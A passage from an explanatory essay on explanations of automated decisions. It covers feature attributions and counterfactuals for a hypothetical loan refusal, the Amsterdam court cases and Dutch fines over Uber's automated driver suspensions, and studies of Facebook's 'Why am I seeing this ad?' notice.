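F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's expected score when only the inputs in S are known. This amounts to revealing Dana's details one at a time, recording how much the score changes when j is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

Suppose the lender adds a 30-point penalty for anyone who has both a missed payment and less than two years at their address. Dana's score falls to 290. If we reveal her details one at a time and fill in the average applicant's values for the rest, the penalty appears only once both facts are known. The address is the second of the two to be revealed in half of the possible orders, and the missed payment is second in the other half, so each is assigned 15 points of the penalty. The attributions are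 now −30 for income and −75 each for the address and the missed payment.

If the missed payment were removed, though, Dana's score would rise by 90 points, to 380, because the whole penalty would go with it. The attribution of 75 points is a reasonable division of the blame, but it does not predict how much her score would rise if she fixed the problem.

The choice of comparison group can matter even more. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender can select the reasons for a refusal in several ways, including by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. If people who barely qualified average $25,000 in income, a year and a half at their address and no missed payments, their average score under the original formula is 380 points. Compared with them, Dana gains 10 points for income, loses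 10 for time at her address and loses 60 for the missed payment. Her income now counts in her favour, although it was one of the reasons for refusing her when she was compared with all applicants.

LIME, another popular method, creates many slightly different versions of Dana's application, gets the model's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Because it picks the versions at random, it can give her different reasons on different runs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compared attribution methods, found that none was best under all conditions. It warns that people who choose a method by reputation may get reasons that sound plausible but are inaccurate; a borrower has no way to notice this.

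A dishonest lender could also exploit these methods to hide discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard cite experiments in which researchers did this with both LIME and SHAP. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used a model that could detect the artificial applications these methods create. It discriminated against real people but not on the artificial applications, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

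### When the missed payment never happened

Now suppose Dana has never missed a payment, and the credit bureau has mixed her up with someone of the same name. With the correct data she would have scored 380, and the lender should have approved her.

None of the three explanations reveals the mistake. They all describe how the formula treats the data on file, and the recorded missed payment lowers Dana's score by 60 points whether or not the record is true. But the ticked box for delinquent credit obligations and the attribution both refer to a missed payment, so she has a better chance of discovering the mistake if she knows she paid on time. The American notice also lists where she can get the report.

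The income counterfactual leaves out the missed payment. It is true, easy to understand and encouraging, but Dana might spend years working towards a salary she does not need. This can happen even if the lender is honest, because a distance measure based on widely varying incomes would select this explanation automatically. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding errors in data, and here a crude list of ticked boxes would help Dana more.

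An explanation that mentions the relevant data may still not help people spot a mistake. For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, ran an online experiment to test whether different explanations helped people notice when a credit decision was wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data or flawed logic. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, participants found it harder to spot incorrect data when the explanation only listed the data the algorithm had used, but they were better at challenging flawed logic.

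Participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025). That confidence was misplaced for people looking at incorrect data. Dana has an advantage over people in an online experiment because she knows her own payment history and wants the loan. Still, the result suggests that showing people their data is not enough to make them find the mistakes in it.

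Freiesleben and colleagues would also give Dana "what-if" access, so she could enter different details and see what the model does. She would enter her application with no missed payments and get 380. If she can also prove that the record is wrong, the lender has to approve her or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Huang and Grote similarly propose letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Lenders would certainly want a limit, because if they returned exact scores, Dana could work out the entire original formula from her own result and three more queries, changing one input each time.

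Suppose instead that the data is correct and Dana thinks the model itself is wrong. A counterfactual might show that someone with her details and just $500 more income would have got the loan. Freiesleben and his co-authors prove that if two such similar people deserve the same decision, the model must have made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake could be approving the other person. Similar people also don't always deserve the same decision, since a lender may rightly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old. An absurd result from LIME proves even less, because it shows at most that the model's estimate is off for someone similar to Dana, and that person may have received the right decision anyway.

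They suggest the lender should instead retrain its model many times, varying arbitrary choices such as the random starting values. Suppose 70 of 100 equally good models refuse Dana and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models get her case wrong, so a lender that picked one of them arbitrarily had at least a 30% chance of making the wrong decision. This assumes that her data is correct and that the lender has no reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. Dana would not have proved the refusal wrong, but she would have a much stronger case for asking a person to review it.

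### The case for demanding a justification

All these methods explain how the model reached its result. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that borrowers also need a justification, meaning a reason why the lender was entitled to decide that way. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science, which separates how someone arrived at an idea from whether good reasons support it. If a lender tells a man that his age of 55 contributed 40% towards his rejection, he still does not know whether the lender was allowed to consider his age.

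Górski thinks that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can use and create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper. He therefore thinks the right to an explanation in EU law should be read as a right to both a technical explanation and a legal justification. For credit, he points to the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. In Europe, Dana could argue that how long she has lived somewhere is not relevant under the directive, and the lender would have to defend using it.

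This would help with bad rules but do little about bad data. The lender could easily justify counting missed payments against people, and Dana's refusal would still be a mistake. A lender could also write a respectable justification for a factor that had little effect on the outcome, so the borrower needs a faithful explanation to know which factor to ask about. Górski bases his argument on legal analysis and experience building such systems, including feedback from users. He has not tested whether borrowers who get a justification do better.

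Lawyers and computer scientists have given lenders little clear guidance on what explanations to provide. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully meet these requirements. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so.

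*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and calls explanation rights a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. That seems too strong for credit. Dana's formula has only three inputs and is easy to explain, and her problem would be the same if a clerk had applied it by hand. A mistake in a file can lead a simple model, as well as a complex one, to a wrong decision, and a notice that leads her to the file could help her get the mistake corrected.

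### What borrowers do with the information

The best field evidence is about how people change their behaviour. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. Some got emails saying they could view their FICO score, a widely used American credit score. These borrowers were late with payments less often and ended up with slightly higher scores. In a survey of some of the borrowers, those who got the emails were also less likely to overestimate their score, which suggests that the information corrected some people's optimism.

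Nobody had refused these borrowers anything, and a score is not much of an explanation. The emails may also have worked partly by reminding people to think about money. But the experiment shows that a cheap message about a person's credit standing can change what people do, even if the average effect is small. If Dana really had missed a payment, she might benefit in the same way.

The main evidence on errors is a study published by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2012, in which 1,001 people checked their credit reports. Of all the participants, about a quarter found a mistake that might have affected their score, and about a fifth got a report changed after disputing it. As a result, 13% had their score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

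So Dana's situation is plausible, and people who look for errors can often get them corrected. However, researchers helped the participants go through their reports, whereas someone who gets a refusal notice has to do this alone. The study also does not show how many people order their report after a refusal. In a 2015 follow-up, the Commission interviewed 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Nearly 70% still believed some of the disputed information was wrong, and about half of those planned to give up disputing it.

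It is harder to find out whether the duty to give reasons makes lenders more careful, because Regulation B applies nationwide and leaves no similar group of lenders without the duty for comparison. Górski cites research suggesting that legal requirements are one of the main reasons financial institutions adopt internal rules on explanation. He also notes that these institutions often prefer simple models that their staff can work with easily. Having to explain every refusal gives lenders another motive to keep their models simple, and their staff may notice when the reasons look absurd. This would benefit even applicants who never read their notices, but evidence about internal rules cannot show that lenders now refuse fewer people by mistake.

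## Uber drivers suspended by software

When four Uber drivers from Britain and Portugal lost their work, they got less explanation than a refused borrower in the United States, who gets at least a few reasons ticked on a form. Uber messaged each driver to say it had deactivated their account for fraud, blocking them from the app. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber told all four that its decision was final.

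The drivers denied committing fraud. In October 2020 their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm* reports that, according to the union, Uber had never shown the drivers any evidence, let them appeal or reported the alleged fraud to the police.

### How drivers lost their accounts

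Uber's software checked trips for signs of fraud and tracked customer ratings. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later concluded that suspected fraud led to a temporary block. Low ratings also led to a temporary block, and to a permanent one if they persisted. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

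Such software can easily flag honest drivers by mistake. A driver who goes around a closed road covers the same extra distance as one who is padding the fare. If Uber named the trip, the driver could probably explain the detour in a few minutes, but if the message mentions only "fraudulent activities", an honest driver can't know what to explain.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the four drivers' deactivations had both legal and similarly significant effects under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the drivers could no longer work through the app and Uber had ended their contracts. The Dutch authority also counted temporary blocks, since a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money from them. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. A shorter suspension means less lost income, but a driver who has just lost access doesn't know how long it will last.

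### What the Amsterdam courts ordered

The union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported the four drivers' case and two others. In one, six British drivers wanted more of their data from Uber, and in the other, three wanted the same from Ola, a smaller ride-hailing company.

The district court decided all three cases in March 2021. Uber told the court that a specialised team investigated every fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains, and the four drivers lost. But the court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, a right no Dutch court had recognised before (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

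On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on Uber's human review. Uber had cited its risk team in Kraków, but it had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the judges had no examples or figures showing that the team had talked to suspended drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. Uber's privacy notice also listed the deactivation of fraudulent users among its automated decisions.

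Three of the four drivers won. The driver who lost was the one whose message had included some details. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought that made real human involvement plausible enough.

The companies now had to disclose much more. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three rulings, quotes the requirement to give the factors behind a decision and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber also had to give the deactivated drivers the personal data behind its decisions so that they could check its accuracy. Drivers need both, because the weights might show that detours count for more than cancelled trips, but only the data can show which of their own trips looked suspicious.

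Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* reports that the rulings went beyond deactivation, with the court also treating assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and computing "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions. Ola had kept a fraud score on each driver without explaining how it calculated the score or how the score affected the driver's earnings, according to the drivers' account in *Data Justice Stories* (2022).

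Both companies argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court ruled that they could protect their secrets by giving partial information, so refusing to disclose anything was neither necessary nor proportionate. The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion in CK's case two years later.

Metikoš calls the outcome a partial victory, because the court held that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. He thinks the wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading, which the Austrian data protection authority had adopted in 2020. The interview Uber gave the fourth driver was better than none, but under the court's ruling it also freed Uber from having to explain how its software had singled the driver out. Article 86 of the AI Act should eventually narrow this gap, since it covers some decisions that people make with a system's help.

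Uber then failed to comply. In October 2023 the district court found that it had sent two of the drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the profiling or the factors in the automated decision. Uber had also argued again that the decision was not automated. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model", according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. By then the penalty of €4,000 a day had run for 146 days and reached €584,000.

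### The French complaint and the fine

A second case had started in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers (usually given as 171, but 172 in Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*). The CNIL passed the complaint to the Dutch authority, which takes the lead on Uber cases because of the company's Amsterdam headquarters. The Dutch authority opened its investigation in April 2021.

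That one complaint has led to three fines. The first, €10 million in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers properly. The second, €290 million in July 2024, was for sending their data to the United States without adequate protection. The third, €824,990,000, was decided on 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The maximum was 4% of Uber's worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion, and PPC Land (2026) calculates that the fine was roughly 46% of that.

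The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions when its software blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that it had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The lack of information made the decisions harder to fight, because a driver who doesn't know that software made the decision has little reason to ask for a human review.

The events almost certainly took place between 2018 and 2022. Both Reuters and the official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, give those dates, while DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) gives 2020 to 2022. The official summary also confirms that Uber has stopped the violations.

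Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. It says its policies include human review and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), it also says it ended the practices in question years ago. Uber disputes the authority's central finding that software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings, and told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

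Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is small for such a large fine, but it covers only one of about five years and excludes drivers the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, who may be a much larger group.

Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. It is also still fighting the fines of 2023 and 2024.

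### What drivers could do alone and what they could not

Uber's procedure for requesting data was poor for drivers who had no help. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the decision behind the first of the three fines, found that Uber had offered its guidance notes only in English and had answered access requests in a form not easily accessible. A French driver could therefore obtain data through the right of access and still be unable to use it. The four drivers in the Amsterdam case asked about the logic of the decisions and were refused.

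These requests were still worth making. Drivers who were refused had something specific to challenge in court, and the data other drivers received became useful once somebody combined it.

The union and Worker Info Exchange mainly gave drivers a lawyer and the ability to keep going for three years through two levels of court, which no single driver had. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme collected cases. Uber may well be right about one driver who gets a message about fraud, and that dispute is private, but when 171 drivers describe similar experiences, a regulator has reason to examine the system that produced them.

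The courts, however, could say little about how that system worked. The three drivers won because Uber failed to prove that people had been meaningfully involved. The Dutch authority could investigate the company itself, and its finding covered drivers in general, including those with low ratings, which were not at issue in the four drivers' case. This fits Edwards and Veale's argument for regulators who can inspect a whole system. But the authority took more than five years, and individual drivers cannot learn from its finding which trip set off the alarm.

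### The Dutch authority's guidance

In March 2025, while it was investigating Uber, the authority opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention. In its draft, it asked for reviewers who have real power to overrule an algorithm and who use it when they should. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, replied in its published comments that having a human present is not enough, and that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". Other respondents suggested considering how far reviewers should be able to justify their decisions, according to the authority's summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). That seems a good test of a team like the one in Kraków, because an employee who has to write down why a driver's detour was fraudulent will at least have to look at the detour.

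The second consultation, on the right to an explanation, opened in April 2026 and closed on 26 May. The 31-page draft requires two explanations, as Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) sets out:

- a general one, which the company gives everybody without waiting for a request, usually before any decision, and which covers the types of data it may use and the overall weight of the factors
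- a specific one, which a person can request afterwards, and which covers the data used in that person's case, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the decision

The company should put the most important points first and let the reader click through for more. It should avoid jargon and vague words such as "may" and "possibly". PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) repeats the draft's example of a bad explanation, in which a lender tells an applicant that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1".

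Under these rules, Uber might have to write to a suspended driver: "We blocked your account because five of your trips last week were at least 40% longer than the route our software predicted. The extra distance was the main factor. The trips are listed below." The driver could then reply that the main bridge was closed that week.

Uber might object that dishonest drivers would learn from this to keep their detours under 40%. The draft allows a company to limit an explanation for such reasons, or to protect trade secrets, but the risk must be concrete. The company must also say that it has withheld information and why, and it cannot refuse to explain altogether. Uber could leave out the percentage and still give honest drivers the list of trips they need.

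The draft is stricter about opaque models, for which the authority thinks no sufficient explanation method exists yet. A company that wants to use one for automated decisions must first work out whether it can meet its duty to explain. It can't meet that duty by asking a language model to explain its own output.

In May 2026 the authority said in a privacy conference's workshop programme that it would publish the guidance later that year (CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*). The final guidance will help only people who know about their rights, and many don't. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

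Drivers may get more from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and the worker can get written reasons.

### Whether drivers got work or money back

Few of the suspended drivers are known to have returned to work for Uber. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported that, in a separate case in early 2021, the Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers within a week. The drivers won by default because Uber did not defend the case, and it is not clear whether any of them drove for Uber again. The appeal rulings of 2023 were mainly about information.

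Uber owed the two drivers the €584,000 in penalties for disobeying the order to explain. It would have owed nothing if it had promptly sent a proper explanation, even if it had kept their accounts closed. It is unclear whether Uber has paid. The fine of August 2026 does not compensate drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action to seek compensation.

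Drivers who claim compensation have to show what they lost. *FareShare* (2025), a US project, built a tool that labour organisers can use to estimate the wages a deactivated driver lost. *FareShare* describes American drivers who learned of their deactivation from a pop-up, text message or email, and who had little notice and no due process until local and state rules began to change this in 2021.

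The largest claim for money on behalf of Uber drivers in Europe concerns their pay. In 2026 a Dutch foundation connected with the earlier campaign brought a collective action for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, argues that Uber unlawfully lets software set drivers' pay and allocate their rides. The foundation obtained trip data through access requests and hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate the damage. Oxera found, in preliminary results, that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% of drivers came to earn less, losing an average of £5,337. These are the claimant's figures and Uber will presumably contest them, but no driver could have calculated them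 from their own records alone.

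## Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice

A Facebook user can open the menu in the corner of an ad, choose "Why am I seeing this ad?" and get an answer within seconds, whereas Uber's drivers had to go to court to ask why they had lost their work. Facebook introduced the notice in 2014, and its parent company, Meta, has since expanded it and brought it to Instagram. Anyone can buy an ad, so researchers can choose the targeting themselves and check whether the notice reports it correctly. They can't test the explanation for a loan refusal in this way.

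### How an ad reaches a viewer

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, distinguish three processes that lead to someone seeing an ad.

Facebook first records what people do on its platform and on many other websites, then infers attributes such as "new mover" or "motherhood". At the time of the study, it also used data brokers, companies that compile records on people from sources such as loyalty cards. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that American advertisers could choose from.

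The advertiser then selects an audience by combining attributes, or uploads a list of email addresses or phone numbers for Facebook to match with accounts. Audiences can be very narrow. *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* (Goga, 2019) gives the example of 3,100 people who lived in Idaho, were in long-distance relationships and were thinking about buying a minivan. The advertiser also sets a bid and a goal, such as reaching as many people as possible.

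Finally, Facebook matches ads to viewers. Many advertisers may want to reach the same person, so Facebook runs an auction among them. The result depends on the bids, Facebook's matching algorithm and who else is advertising at that moment.

The notice that Andreou's team studied described only the advertiser's selection. A separate page, Ad Preferences, listed traits Facebook had inferred, but 97% of the reasons it gave for them were vague. For example, it might tell a user that she had liked a page related to an interest without naming the page. Neither the notice nor Ad Preferences explained the auction.

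### Five properties of a notice

Andreou and colleagues defined five properties that a notice can have: correctness, completeness, personalisation, consistency and determinism. They illustrated them with this audience:

A = (a1 AND a2) OR a3 OR NOT a4

Suppose the advertiser sells insurance to renters. It targets anyone who has recently moved (a1) and is engaged (a2), who likes its page (a3), or who does not own their home (NOT a4). Maya has recently moved and is engaged. She owns her home and has never liked the insurer's page, so she is in the audience only because of a1 and a2.

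| Notice to Maya | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "The insurer wants to reach people who recently moved and are engaged." | Correct and complete |
| "The insurer wants to reach people who recently moved." | Correct but incomplete |
| "The insurer wants to reach people who recently moved. It may also want to reach people who live in Lyon." | Misleading, because the insurer never chose a location, and also incomplete |
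| "The insurer wants to reach people who play tennis." | Incorrect, even if Maya plays tennis |

The first notice is personalised, since it leaves out the conditions Maya doesn't meet. A notice that gave everyone the whole formula would be harder to read, but it would show Maya that the insurer mainly wanted to reach renters. Notices are consistent if another person who matches the same conditions as Maya gets the same notice, and deterministic if Maya gets the same notice each time she sees an ad with this targeting.

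A notice that is correct in this sense is not always a faithful explanation. It has to list something the advertiser asked for, but that may have had little to do with why the ad reached this viewer. If the insurer had also required people to be over 18, "the insurer wants to reach adults" would be correct, but Maya would learn almost nothing from it.

### Testing the notice with real ads

The researchers wrote a browser extension that copied ads and their notices from the Facebook feeds of 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives. It collected 26,173 ads, but the researchers didn't know how other advertisers had targeted them. So they ran 135 campaigns of their own, with harmless ads for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, aimed at people who had installed the extension. For most campaigns they bid about three times what Facebook suggested, to make sure the ads were shown. Ninety-six campaigns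 reached at least one of these people, which gave the researchers 254 notices to compare with the actual targeting.

Each notice had a definite part ("one reason you're seeing this ad") and usually a second part listing other possible reasons, such as age and location. The definite part never contained more than one attribute, even though 79 of the campaigns required two or three.

The attribute shown was usually the least informative one. In 23 campaigns the team combined two attributes of the same type, such as two interests, and the notice always showed the more common of the two. If the team targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the notice showed only video games. A dishonest advertiser could hide a sensitive interest by adding a very common one. A more common interest excludes fewer viewers and hides the sensitive one more reliably.

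The notice showed no exclusions in the three campaigns that tested them. If a landlord's ad excluded some group, the people who saw it would not have learned this from the notice.

Some notices were also misleading. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet every notice suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people who lived in a particular place. That place was always where the viewer was. The researchers did not think Facebook was doing this deliberately.

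The 35 acquaintances were not a representative sample of Facebook's users, but even one incomplete notice shows that notices can be incomplete. The rule about common attributes is less certain because Facebook did not confirm it, though it fits all 52 notices the team collected to test it.

### Meta's case for the notice

According to Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete*, Facebook replied that people in its own tests preferred a few reasons to a detailed list, and that it designed the notice to help them adjust their settings. Facebook also said it was working on the location problem and expected its review of new ads to catch malicious advertisers before their ads ran. The preference for short notices is believable, but it doesn't explain why the single reason should be the most common attribute, since a notice of the same length could give the rarest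 one.

Facebook soon fixed some of what the study had criticised. It stopped offering advertisers the data brokers' attributes, which notices had never named. The 2014 version of the notice had listed only broad categories, such as women over 18 in the United States, according to Digiday's *Ad buyers see gaps in Facebook’s new ad-transparency tool*. In 2019 Facebook began to give more reasons and more detailed ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes it Easier to Understand Why an Ad is Shown*. It also began that year to list the businesses that had uploaded a user's details, according to Meta's *Understand Why You’re Seeing Certain Ads* (2019). The study's findings about single attributes therefore describe the notice in 2018.

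Even a fuller list would not always reveal what an advertiser was trying to do. Meta has removed targeting attributes such as inferred political leaning, religion and ethnicity. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) examined political ads from before the 2022 US midterm elections and found that major advertisers had got around the change by targeting harmless-looking attributes that closely followed political and racial divisions. If a campaign picked fans of a certain kind of music because most of them are white, a notice that mentioned the music would be correct and complete, but the viewer would still not know that the campaign was after white voters.

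The biggest change to the notice came in February 2023, when Pavón (2023), in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, announced that the notice would also summarise, by topic, how a person's activity on and off Meta's apps "may inform the machine learning models" that choose ads. For the first time, the notice covered some of what Meta itself does as well as what the advertiser asked for. It also got more links to the ad settings. The new version started on Facebook and had reached Instagram's feed, Stories and Reels by April 2025.

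Pavón, who worked on privacy at Meta, said outside privacy experts had consistently asked for this. He hoped it would help people "feel more secure" and make Meta more accountable.

In *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising*, Meta engineers Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023) explain that the new notice was hard to build because the models use extremely complex data and connect people's activity to ads in ways that are not intuitive. The ad system also chains several models together, and the notice has to appear within one or two seconds, while the person is still looking at the ad.

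### When Meta's software finds the audience

Advertisers no longer need to describe their audience in detail. Meta's Advantage+ audience tool, introduced in 2022, uses AI to find suitable people based on data such as past purchases, browsing, and how similar users reacted to ads.

Suppose a gym chain asks Meta to find new members and specifies only "adults in the United States". Its ad reaches 50,000 of those 250 million adults. A notice that repeats the gym's instruction is correct and complete by the 2018 definitions, but it applies equally to the 249,950,000 adults who did not see the ad. The notice is close to a placebic explanation because it leaves out how Meta's model picked one adult in 5,000.

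Meta could try to explain the model's choice instead, but the model may have combined hundreds of weak signals, many with no everyday name, and a short reason would have to leave most of them out. A feature attribution would have the same problems as it did for Dana's loan score, and a summary by topic would simplify it further. A counterfactual might be that Maya would not have seen the gym's ad if a shoe company had bid two cents more, which could be true but would give her nothing to act on. "Our software predicted that you were more likely than most people to respond" would also be true, but of nearly every ad she sees.

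Outsiders would find it hard to check such reasons. Andreou's team could check Facebook's explanations because it had chosen the targeting itself. A researcher who buys an ad today and lets Meta choose the audience knows what she asked for but not what information the model used.

Australian researchers ran into this problem with ordinary ads. *Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature* (Angus, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) describes the Australian Ad Observatory. By February 2023, 1,817 volunteers had installed its browser plug-in, which copied the Facebook ads they saw and the data behind the notices. In about 40% of nearly 790,000 ad sightings, the only reasons listed were age, gender and location. Another 27% also listed an interest.

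In January 2023, just before the redesign, two members of the team also read the notices on 180 ads in their own Facebook and Instagram feeds. One ad was for a performing arts centre in Brisbane, and its notice said the viewer was seeing it because they were over 18 and lived in Australia. The centre probably wasn't advertising to every adult in the country. It may have chosen a narrower audience that the notice left out, or it may have chosen all adults and Meta's software narrowed the audience. The viewer couldn't tell which from the notice.

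One of the two had been shopping for sneakers online and saw many sneaker ads, whose notices mentioned only age and location. This person also got an ad for children's school shoes. Its notice gave visits to the brand's Facebook and Instagram pages as the reason, but the person was certain of never having interacted with them. The person had chatted about the shoes on Messenger, another Meta app, and had made a purchase in a department store using a membership card. Either might have been the real reason, or neither, and people who distrust a notice end up guessing in this way.

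### Whether people can see less of an unwanted topic

*Improving Findability and Actionability of Privacy Controls for Online Behavioral Advertising* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling users in 2019 that they could find out why they were seeing an ad and change their preferences. By this standard, a notice works if it helps people change the ads they get. This matters most to people who find certain ads upsetting. Some women have complained for years that they could not stop ads about pregnancy and children's health that brought back a trauma, and dieting ads can make things worse for people with a history of disordered eating.

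Meta offers a "See less" button for such topics. Meta promises that using it will reduce ads about the topic and stop advertisers from targeting the person through an interest in it, but warns that some ads may still appear. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested the button early in 2024 with 201 people recruited online. Each participant was assigned either parenting or body weight control and submitted ads from their Facebook feed in three rounds about a week apart. After the first round, 74 randomly chosen participants marked "See less" for their topic.

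The researchers scored each ad 1 if it was about the topic, 0.5 if it was somewhat related and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Topic and group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

For both topics, people who used the button did better than those who didn't, but neither difference was statistically significant. Castleman and Korolova conclude that the button is ineffective. That may be too strong, because each person contributed at most 22 ads, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also asked participants who had seen no ads on their topic to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta.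 Someone trying to avoid baby ads would probably stay away from the Pampers site. Still, the button didn't do enough for a person who wants the ads to stop, since people who had used it still got them a week later.

The notices did little to help them work out why. If a notice lists an interest, the viewer can mark that topic "See less", and if it mentions a customer list, the viewer can go to a setting for that list. But for most of the topic-related ads in the last round, the notice listed only age, gender, language and country, which left the viewer nothing useful to change. A person who had asked to see less about weight loss and then got an ad for a diet plan might learn only that it was aimed at adults in the United States.

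Castleman and Korolova also looked at local ads, such as those with a local phone number or a town's name. For 67% of them, the notice gave only generic reasons. Something must have directed an ad for a nearby clinic to people who lived near it, so the notice left out at least one important factor. Automated targeting would explain this, but Meta does not disclose which ads use Advantage+, so the researchers could not confirm it. They categorized only the advertiser's choices, and did not test whether the activity topics added in 2023 were accurate or more useful.

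### How many people open the notice

Meta does not seem to have published how often people open the notice. In a survey of American adults, *Seeing Ad Transparency More Clearly* found that people were aware of ad transparency tools but knew little about them and did not use them often. Over four weeks, researchers asked 60 people about 4,251 ads they had seen online. The participants wanted an explanation for around 30% of the ads, but telling a researcher so takes less effort than looking for the explanation in a menu.

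*Seeing Ad Transparency More Clearly* also compared people who got no targeting information, a little or a lot. Those who got the most knew more about the transparency tools afterwards and felt more able to use them, but they felt just as watched as everyone else. That counts against the idea that fuller notices make people feel less watched, although the survey didn't measure whether people could control their ads any better. A later section covers experiments on whether a notice also changes how persuasive an ad is.

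Even an excellent notice would reach only people who saw the ad. Angus and colleagues point out that each notice explains one ad to one user at one time. A woman who never sees ads for better-paid jobs has no notice to open, and a man who sees them cannot learn from his notice that she was left out.

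## Public ad libraries and the European rules on ad transparency

Anyone can search a public ad library, so a woman who was never shown ads for better-paid jobs can look for them there. Meta opened one in 2018, and Google and other companies soon followed. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires the largest platforms to have one.

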